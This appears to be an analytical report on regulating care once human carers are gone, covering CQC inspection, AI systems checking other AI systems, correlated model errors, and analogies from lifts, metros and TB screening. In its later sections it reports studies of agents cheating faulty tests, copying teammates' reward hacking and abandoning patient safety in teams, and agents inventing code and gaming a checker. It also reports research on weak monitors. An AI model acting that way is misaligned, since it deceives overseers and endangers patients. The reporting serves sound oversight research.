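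Random sampling also works badly when machine faults cluster, as when a bad software update affects every resident on a single day. An inspector who picked that day would find the fault almost at once and could then trace it through every similar record, but one who picked other days would miss it, however many files they read.

When CQC checks how councils carry out their social care duties, its assessors typically follow only six cases, while the average council has 5,600 people in long-term care, according to Community Care's *Assessors’ lack of social work experience among criticisms of CQC council checks*. If 2% of cases were faulty and the assessors chose at random, six cases would include a faulty one only 11% of the time. The assessors also use other evidence and are not trying to estimate an error rate, but council leaders still questioned the number of cases.

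### Research on inspectors' judgements

Studies of inspection provide more evidence on whether inspectors agree with each other than on how much of the poor care they find. Measuring how much they find would require an independent count of the poor care in each home, including what the inspectors missed.

As part of its rebuilding, CQC commissioned the King's Fund, a health charity, to review research on regulation. *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Boyd and colleagues that surveyed and observed CQC inspectors. Groups of inspectors gave more consistent ratings than individuals did, which matters for care homes, where a single inspector may do the whole visit. Inspectors' professions and previous experience explained only a small part of the variation in ratings and did not affect reliability overall.

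That last finding is about agreement between inspectors, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that experience of care is unimportant. Two inspectors who both fail to notice that a resident is dehydrated will agree. When the study took place, inspectors could also question experienced staff in every home, which may have made up for gaps in their own knowledge.

Detailed rules do not remove the need for judgement either. Fenney and colleagues cite research by Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), who found that very specific standards could make inspectors less consistent. Inspectors had too many items to check, so each made their own selection. This suggests that if a regulator lost its experienced inspectors, giving new ones a longer checklist would not make up for the loss.

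How much inspection improves care is also uncertain. Dash cites a 2018 report by Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, which found it difficult to identify a significant effect of inspections and ratings on providers' performance, though its interviews suggested that contact with inspectors could prompt improvements. Providers told Dash that ratings were inconsistent and some of their poorer homes had better ratings than their best ones. Providers have an interest in criticising their regulator, but this complaint is more credible than most because it includes ratings that were too generous.

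### What the Dash review found

In May 2024, the government asked Penelope Dash, chair of a local health board in London, to review CQC. CQC had recently introduced a new assessment framework, computer systems and staff structure at about the same time. Dash and her team analysed its performance data and spoke to around 300 people.

The figures on CQC's activity come from its own data:

- CQC estimated that about 19% of the locations it could inspect had never had a rating.
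- It carried out about 6,700 inspections and assessments in 2023/24, compared with about 15,800 in 2019/20.
- The average rating was 3.9 years old in July 2024, and the oldest for a social care service dated from February 2016.
- After an "inadequate" rating, the average wait for another inspection was 136 days in 2024, up from 87 in 2015. After "requires improvement" it was 360 days, up from 142.

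These figures cover hospitals, surgeries and other services as well as social care. Dash found it difficult to study trends using CQC's data. Small differences between years may therefore mean little, but the overall decline is too large to dismiss.

Her findings on expertise rest much more on testimony. It is documented that in 2023 CQC replaced three directorates, each specialising in one sector, with mixed local teams. Existing inspectors kept their specialisms and CQC still assigned new ones to a sector, but a short-staffed team could send someone to inspect a type of service they did not know. Providers consistently told Dash that inspection teams had become less expert and less senior. Some CQC staff agreed, and one former senior inspector said that colleagues had "lost their professional home".

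The best-known example is also testimony, which Dash heard in an interview. *Government acts after report highlights failings at regulator*, the July 2024 announcement of her interim findings, mentioned a care home inspector who had never met a person with dementia. This does not establish how many inspectors were equally inexperienced, but it suggests that CQC could appoint an inspector without this basic experience at a time when England had well over a million care workers to recruit from.

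Dash criticised CQC for letting too much of its collective expertise disappear. She did not think every assessor needed to have worked in the sector, and she noted that experience alone does not make someone credible. By the same reasoning, the regulator of an automated service could manage with some inspectors who had never been carers if their colleagues had been.

### What CQC has rebuilt

CQC has reversed much of the 2023 reorganisation. It now has four chief inspectors, each leading a group of inspectors who specialise in one area (CQC, 2025). Adult social care has its own inspectorate again. CQC is also replacing the single framework with four separate ones, and published drafts of them in March 2026. CQC's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026) scheduled the trials for June to October and a final evaluation for November.

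Individual inspectors are also taking on portfolios of services. They receive the information about each service and act as its regular contact, although they may not carry out its inspections. CQC tried this with about 1,500 social care services from September 2025 and began a wider rollout in London in summer 2026. An inspector who follows the same homes for years could learn what is normal for each one, as a carer does with residents. This may be one of the more valuable changes for a home with few staff.

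Inspection numbers have only partly recovered. They fell from 15,757 in 2019 to 3,253 in 2024, according to RWK Goodman's *CQC inspection numbers*. CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* reports 9,646 assessments completed by late August 2026, ahead of its target of 9,000 by the end of September. If the count began when CQC set the target in April 2025, that is about 6,800 a year. In 2026 CQC also introduced shorter inspections for some services with old ratings of "good". These should raise the numbers further but will examine less in each home.

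Inspection remains weakest for care at home, where staff also have the least oversight from colleagues. Social Care Today's *Care ratings are out of sight, but far from out of mind* (2026) reports an analysis of CQC's data from May 2026 by the Homecare Association, which represents homecare providers. The analysis found that 83.5% of community social care services had either never been inspected or had a rating more than four years old, up from 70% in 2025 and 60% in 2024. Care homes were in a better position. *What is the CQC (Care Quality Commission)?*, a guide on a care home directory, cites CQC figures showing that 12.7% had no rating in September 2025.

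### AI in the inspector's hands

CQC hopes that AI will let its inspectors do more. It received more than £480,000 of government money for an eight-month pilot, due to end in May 2026, of software that records and transcribes conversations during inspections. Badger has described AI as a way to free inspectors to observe, and CQC is now exploring whether AI could also support regulatory decisions.

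Transcription is a modest use of AI that could help if inspectors spend the time they save with residents. It would help less in an unstaffed home, where there are fewer conversations to record. Using AI to support decisions is riskier, because an inspector who reads an AI summary of a home's records before forming a view is open to automation bias. CQC has promised to govern and oversee whatever it adopts, which will again require people who can tell when the software is wrong.

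Badger also spoke of inspectors entering care homes "either virtually or physically". Virtual visits would allow more frequent checks, especially in remote areas. But an inspector watching remotely cannot smell urine or feel that a room is cold, and the provider's equipment would determine what they saw. CQC's published method still requires all observation to take place on site.

### Shortages of American surveyors

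The United States has had trouble recruiting nursing home inspectors even though it has a large nursing home workforce. In 2023, after a year-long investigation, the Senate's Special Committee on Aging reported that 31 states and Washington, D.C., had inspector vacancy rates of around 20% or more, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing home inspection staff troubles increasing*. In nine states at least half of inspector positions were vacant, with the highest rates in Kentucky (83%), Alabama (80%) and Idaho (71%). States blamed the shortages mainly on uncompetitive pay.

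In a letter to the states, the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2022) cited a finding that 71% of nursing homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard survey by May 2021. The pandemic explains part of that figure because it disrupted routine visits, but about 4,500 homes (29.8%) were still overdue in August 2022. Surveyors had also become busier before the pandemic, as complaint inspections rose from 47,000 in 2011 to 71,000 in 2018.

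More recent figures from Virginia suggest a slow recovery. The Virginia Department of Health's *Nursing Home Oversight Plan* (2026) reports that the state had cleared every home on its overdue list from 2021 and 2022, but still had 69 from 2023, 94 from 2024 and seven from 2025. Many states have turned to private contractors. *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), attributes this to staff shortages and backlogs. Contractors can reduce a backlog, but they recruit from the same pool of experienced people as the states do.

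### Recruiting after the occupation has gone

CQC tries to recruit people with a background in health or social care. A nurse or care home manager already knows what a good home looks like, and CQC can teach them the regulations and how to gather evidence. Once nobody works in care, CQC can't keep recruiting this way, because there are no new carers to gain the experience it looks for.

The effect would be delayed. In the first years after withdrawal, regulators might find recruiting unusually easy, since many experienced carers would be looking for work. Some of them could inspect homes for 20 years or more. Their knowledge of care would become dated, but they would still see residents, so they may keep more of their skill than remote supervisors.

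Other regulators try to keep their inspectors' experience recent. Experts told Fenney and colleagues that in Australia and the Netherlands, people may work as inspectors for a few years and then return to practice. Some Australian regulators limit how long advisers can continue after leaving clinical work. If a care regulator set that limit at five years, it would have no eligible advisers five years after the last carer left, even though thousands of former carers might still be of working age.

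A regulator could instead train inspectors from scratch by having them shadow experienced colleagues, study old cases and spend time with residents. Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, already has its inspectors shadow each other's visits and discuss difficult cases. Such training would preserve much of the craft of inspection for a while. However, trainees would see only automated homes, and would have no direct experience of what a good carer notices or how quickly one responds. If care gradually declined, inspectors two or three generations later could end up judging every home against the lower standard.

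The regulator could also recruit from the companies that build and run the machines. Their engineers would understand how the systems fail, which former carers might not. But the regulator would then depend on the industry it inspects for nearly all its expertise. Fenney and colleagues discuss this risk of regulatory capture, in which inspectors become too close to the organisations they oversee. They argue that regulators should manage the tension deliberately rather than hire generalists to avoid it. After human workers withdraw, few experts from outside the industry would be left to provide a balance.

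### Specialist advisers and people who have used care

CQC can add clinicians, pharmacists and other specialists to an inspection team. These professions could survive long after human care work had disappeared, because hospitals would still need them. A pharmacist could judge whether a dispensing machine handles late doses safely. A nurse could examine residents for pressure sores or signs of dehydration, which would provide evidence independent of the home's own system. Engineers could test the machines, as technical inspectors test lifts.

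These advisers are less likely to know about everyday care. A hospital pharmacist may never have helped someone with dementia to eat, and might not notice that a feeding device offers each spoonful slightly too soon. Fenney and colleagues also report that when CQC introduced specialist advisers in 2013, inspectors sometimes thought the advisers recorded evidence poorly, while the advisers thought the inspectors didn't understand the issues deeply enough. Relations improved as inspectors helped the advisers document their judgements. If the inspectors no longer knew care work either, neither group could supply the missing knowledge of everyday care.

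Serving professionals also have limited time to inspect. Fenney and colleagues cite research from 2017 which found that headteachers who inspected schools for Ofsted often struggled to fit inspections around their own jobs. However, Ofsted told Fenney and colleagues that it now has no difficulty finding enough headteachers.

Experts by Experience have a different kind of knowledge, gained, for example, from living in a care home or visiting a parent in one every week. They may put residents at ease and know what to ask them. They can recognise loneliness, or a routine that suits the home better than its residents. An automated home would need their perspective more than most, because its records might show that every task had been done on time even if residents had these problems.

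CQC has not always used these people well. Fenney and colleagues describe concerns that some had too little experience of the kind of service they visited, and CQC found that they received no feedback on the reports they had contributed to. They usually cannot judge clinical questions, such as whether an infection or a new drug is making a resident drowsy.

Their experience would also change over time. The first Experts by Experience to visit an automated home would remember care from people and could compare the two. Later ones would have received care only from machines. They might be very good at spotting when a machine worked badly, but less likely to notice the absence of something that only a human carer had provided.

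## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

If people who understand care work are hard to find, a second AI system could monitor the first. It would take over noticing problems and judging them, the two tasks that suffer most when carers leave, and would alert a person only when something looked wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents already produce more than people can meaningfully review. Developers routinely use language models to grade the work of other models.

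### Monitors, second opinions and panels

A monitor reads the first system's records as they appear. *DxDirector* describes a monitor for an AI system that works through a medical diagnosis step by step. The monitor is a second model, GPT-4o, which receives each step of the reasoning and any results that doctors supply, such as a potassium level. Software selects the ten safety checks that best match the situation, and the monitor marks the case green or red. Red cases go to a physician. The monitor can use only what is recorded, so it would have found nothing wrong with the log of the missed Parkinson's tablet.

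A second model can also repeat the work or review it afresh. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by an AI model, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being a different model.

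A panel gives several models the same case and refers it to a person when their answers differ. Rule-based software can also act as a checker. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a program that tests each action a clinical AI proposes against fixed rules before allowing it. Such a program should make different mistakes from a language model, but it can block only actions that someone thought to write a rule against. The paper presents a proof of concept and claims no clinical benefit.

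### What AI checkers do well

An AI checker does not tire and can read every record, so it does not have to choose 30 files as the inspector does. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, describes a system that searched the charts of about 9,000 patients for side effects of cancer treatment in ten minutes, down from nine weeks. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, on detecting infections after surgery. It caught every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, but it flagged about 31% of the patients who had no infection.

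People often do this work poorly. More than 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never reach official reports, according to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. In Boockvar and colleagues' study, a checklist used by nursing assistants missed nearly half of acute illnesses. An AI checker with good data might well outperform the people who left, but none of these studies compared an AI checker with care staff. The hospital systems also relied on notes by doctors and nurses who had examined the patients, and a home without carers would have no such notes.

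### Two checkers that miss the same errors

A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *q* of errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each checker misses 10% of errors independently, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4%. The table applies this to the earlier care system, which makes 730 errors a year.

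| Correlation | Share both miss | Errors missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 34 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 47 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 60 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 73 |

A single checker would miss 73 errors. A second checker would catch 66 of those if its misses were independent of the first's, but only 26 if their misses had a correlation of 0.6.

Overlap between the checker and the system it checks can do even more damage. Suppose the checker repeats all 1,000 daily decisions and, like the care system, gets one in 500 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same decision once or twice a year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong about 439 times a year. Comparing their answers will reveal these shared errors only when the two systems give different wrong answers.

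Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs fail on them.

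### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a different measure. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

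Larger panels do not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *k* correlated judges are worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

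Reporting disagreements between models may be better than taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, though, at least one model had the right answer. Reporting every disagreement would therefore have flagged about nine in ten of the vote's errors, but whoever received the reports would have needed to know some Colombian law to tell which model was right.

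The newest measurements, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), cover GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, much stronger models from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives a similar figure, 7.4, for judges with an 8% error rate at that correlation. The correlation of 0.6 in the care example is therefore realistic for leading models, at least on this kind of task.

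Weaker models shared far fewer mistakes with the strong ones. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. At those rates, a strong and a weak judge would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges. The strong and weak pair would also disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for the strong pair, so someone would have to settle more than five times as many disputes for a small gain in safety.

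In a study of 2,133 written medical cases by Zöller and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, AI models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. A care provider that replaces its last human carer with a second AI system may therefore lose the checker whose mistakes least resemble the first system's.

Checkers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers. In a sample of 58 cases from the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. A second checker should reach its own conclusion before it sees the first one's.

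### Teams of agents

Several agents could divide up the work and watch each other. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build software to decide which intensive-care patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. This was impossible, because catching enough of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. The researchers wanted to see how much safety the agents would give up. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, usually running each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

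The teams' software was less safe. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the share of sepsis cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower than for the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on the other.

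Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker in the news task.

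Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Giving the agents a group chat partly helped some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. Gaube and colleagues' advice to assign oversight explicitly seems to apply to AI agents too. The study covered only Claude models and used another Claude model to read the transcripts and label the agents' behaviour, so its explanation of the gap depends on an AI checker.

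*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, involving 20,111 agents, on whether agents copy each other's cheating. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running GPT-5.6-luna alone, 7% cheated. Once a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

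Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated. Rejecting the cheats did not stop the behaviour from spreading. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

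Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen in care. But care software could easily contain a similar faulty test. If a system accepts "dispensed" as proof that a resident has taken a dose, an agent can pass the check without making sure the resident took it. A provider would be wise to hide rejected work from other agents.

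### Weak judges and strong systems

A checker may be less capable than the system it checks, perhaps because the provider wanted a cheap one or because no other system is as capable as the newest. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors scalable oversight. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them.

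*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that few of the public know well. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the results.

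This result is mildly encouraging for care after human workers have withdrawn, because the human judges were not experts. They still got more than 40% of the answers wrong, although the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject.

A critic may be enough without a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. A judge can check a claim about code by working through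 an example, but it may have no way to check a claim that a care home resident looks unwell.

Weak supervision also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures that gap with Elo ratings. In chess, where these ratings originated, a 400-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 91%. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a task about hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were even lower when the systems being overseen were stronger.

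### What AI checkers still need from outside

A checker needs a standard of correct work that does not come from the system it checks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that a second agent can inherit the first agent's misreading of a task by reading the first agent's code, reasoning or tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 attempts in which AI agents had checked their own code but the code still failed an outside test. In 28.5% of these attempts, the work and the check shared an unproven assumption or an error.

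Using different programs does not help if they share the same wrong definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs, written in different languages, that agreed on seven published counts from a satellite catalogue. Three of the counts were wrong, one of them too high by a factor of more than four, because both programs misread the catalogue's status codes in the same way. The first correction, made after reading the documentation, still got two codes wrong. In care, any number of checkers would approve the missed tablet if they all took "dispensed" to mean "swallowed".

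Someone competent also has to make a test set, a collection of cases with known right answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small one to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. But Amoei and colleagues calculate that if about 1% of cases involve serious harm, a hospital needs around 1,000 cases to expect ten harmful ones. They also propose that a hospital set a limit on how often a clinician and a model may err together. If the results were too uncertain to show whether the pair was within that limit, the hospital would have to assess more cases or restrict where it uses the model. In their example, a pair with truly independent errors would be shown to be within the limit only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. No single care home could collect that many, so providers would have to pool their cases.

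AI can reduce this work but not eliminate it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of known answers needed. Experienced carers could prepare a test set before they leave, but new drugs and devices would gradually make it out of date. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI judges screen hospital systems' output and people review flagged cases, and adds that people must regularly recalibrate the judges. After withdrawal, a provider would have to find those people elsewhere or use later outcomes, such as hospital admissions, to tell which judgements were right.

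Finally, somebody has to receive the alarm. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to take it. In one study in the oncology review, the AI caught about 95% of side effects, but only about 15% of its alarms were correct. If a care checker had the same false alarm rate as the infection screener, it would raise about 305 false alarms in 1,000 decisions, alongside two real errors. People soon ignore alarms that are usually false. A better model would raise far fewer, but even a correct alarm about the missed tablet would need someone who could look under the bed and knew whether a late dose was safe.

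## Where machines already work without practitioners nearby

Some services have run for decades without the workers who once oversaw them, and others began in places where such workers were never available. Lifts, driverless metros, tuberculosis screening and video game decompilation all use machines for work that would otherwise need a trained person. They catch errors in different ways, not all of which would work in care.

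### Lifts

Lift attendants started and stopped the car, lined it up with the floor by eye, worked the doors and watched over the passengers. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but attendants remained common for decades, partly because passengers did not trust a lift without one. When New York's attendants went on strike in 1945, people could not reach many offices, and landlords became keener to replace the attendants. The economist James Bessen later found that, of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator was the only one that automation had eliminated.

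Even when lifts had attendants, the main protection against a falling car was mechanical. If a car descends too fast, a device called an overspeed governor trips the safety gear, which clamps the car to its guide rails. Springs apply the brake unless electricity holds it off, so a power cut stops the lift. Electrical contacts on the landing doors prevent the lift from running normally while a door is open. Design codes, such as ASME A17.1 in North America and EN 81 in Europe, specify what these parts must do.

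People still test lifts. British law generally requires a competent person to examine a workplace passenger lift thoroughly every six months. The American code requires yearly tests and a more demanding test every five years, traditionally with a full load at full speed. The examiner trips the safety gear to see whether the car stops, rather than relying on the lift's controller to report whether the gear works.

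Many American states also license lift mechanics, who usually learn the trade over several years as apprentices. They and the designers now hold the knowledge that keeps passengers safe. Few people can still stop a lift level with the floor by hand, as attendants did, but this does no harm because the lift levels itself and passengers can see when it hasn't. Passengers also report most everyday breakdowns, since anyone stuck between floors will press the alarm.

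### Driverless metros

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless train line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. In 2012, Paris finished converting Line 1, which had had drivers since 1900. Dozens of lines around the world now run with no staff on board.

The international standards for automated metros list what a driver does besides driving, including watching the track for people and obstacles, making sure that nobody is caught in the doors, checking the condition of the train, and detecting fire or smoke. For each grade of automation, they set out which functions staff perform and which the system must take over. IEC 62267, the safety standard for trains without drivers, applies only to lines with their own separate track. The care sector has no comparable list of what carers notice while they are doing something else.

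On many train lines, platform doors keep people off the track. Signalling equipment keeps trains apart without help from staff, and applies the brakes if it loses contact with a train. Staff in a control room watch camera images, talk to passengers over an intercom, hold trains at stations and send colleagues to deal with problems. A stopped train is usually safe, though a train on fire in a tunnel should normally carry on to the next station.

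Serious accidents on driverless trains are rare, but they do happen. In 1993 a train in Osaka failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off backwards because a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and more than a dozen people were hurt. In 2022 an elderly passenger died after becoming trapped at the platform doors on one of Shanghai's driverless lines.

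In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a staff member took over an empty train after a fault and was driving it by hand when it collided with an automated train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people. Officials blamed human error. Driving by hand is rare on an automated line, so it fits Bainbridge's description of a job that people must do under difficult conditions with little practice.

Operators of driverless railways still rely on the knowledge of control room staff, maintenance depot staff and signalling engineers. A new line can open without ever employing a driver, but it still has to recruit people who understand railways.

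### Tuberculosis screening

Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have never had enough radiologists to read chest X-rays. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) says tuberculosis screening programmes may use software "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains the decision. Its expert group reviewed three independent evaluations of three programs, all using X-rays the developers could not have trained on. The evaluators set each program to catch 90% of confirmed cases and compared its false alarms with those of human readers. Accuracy varied widely among both programs and people, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The group thought the comparison might even overstate how well humans read X-rays in practice, since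 in many clinics the reader is a general practitioner with no radiology training.

The software checked only for tuberculosis, though, while a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray may also notice a tumour. The expert group listed this narrow focus as a drawback and had no data on whether such programs could tell one lung disease from another.

WHO has since tested more products. It approved six in June 2025 after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Anyone who screens positive should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. This is usually a molecular test for the bacterium's DNA in sputum, so the result does not depend on the X-ray or how it was read.

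#### Setting the threshold

The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a chosen threshold go on to the sputum test. A lower threshold misses fewer cases but sends more healthy people for the test. The same program at the same threshold can perform very differently in different places, so WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* describes how programmes can set their own thresholds. In a calibration study, everyone gives a sputum sample, whatever their score. If 2% of the population has tuberculosis and the software catches about 90% of cases, the study needs about 6,900 people to estimate the share of cases caught to within five percentage points.

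Few programmes can afford this. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Médecins Sans Frontières used with a mobile X-ray truck in Manila. The laboratory could take 30 of the truck's referrals a day and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. Radiologists on the truck had been referring the same share. The team started with a threshold of 25 out of 100, raised it to 28 after two weeks because the laboratory could not keep up, and eight months later raised it to 32.

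The team checked the last change against 340 confirmed cases. A threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 laboratory tests and missed seven of the cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88, about a quarter. The programme could not have known this without the laboratory results. It also still had radiologists who could overrule the software, so it is not an example of full withdrawal.

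#### What the laboratory does not see

The sputum test is very good at exposing false alarms because everyone with a high score takes it, but it exposes misses only if some people with low scores take it too. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 52,835 people in Uganda. The programme did not ask for sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

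The estimated accuracy of the software therefore depends on a guess. If 0.1% of the people with the lowest scores would have tested positive, the software caught 79.1% of cases at the manufacturer's threshold. If 0.3% would have, it caught only 65.6%. Across all 43,886 people, the two assumptions give about 44 and about 132 missed cases.

A programme could replace the guess by testing some low scorers at random, but misses this rare take many tests to find. If the true rate were 0.1%, a programme that tested 1,000 low scorers would have a 37% chance of finding no cases. WHO's toolkit suggests instead having a human reader recheck all the abnormal X-rays and a tenth of the normal ones. This option still needs a reader, but that person could work remotely.

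Staff in Manila told Carnimeo and colleagues that they could accept the system missing some cases because a person whose disease progressed would probably come back with symptoms. This meant that patients had to notice the system's failures themselves.

### Video game decompilation

Decompilation means working backwards from a finished program to source code that people can read. Volunteers do it to old games to study them, fix them or run them on new machines. In matching decompilation, the strictest kind, the new code must produce a file byte-for-byte identical to the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents because they can check their own attempts for hours without a person to grade them.

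Decompiling a medium-sized game used to take a team years. On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced that it would close. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). People were copying unfinished projects, completing them with AI and contributing little in return. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some communities have given up altogether.

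Encounter did not object to AI itself, and thought it could greatly speed up the work with human guidance and review. Many volunteers are still active, so the trade is shrinking but not extinct.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows how much depends on the way agents' work is checked. It describes using AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. Agents had invented some logic and removed other parts they thought unnecessary.

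The reviewer had let this through partly because nobody had defined what counted as correct. It had also relied on the other agents' comments justifying their changes, when it should have compared the code with the original. Heumann then added an automatic test that made this comparison. The agents at first tried to cheat the test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, but the project now has 99% of the game's functions, and 83% match the original exactly.

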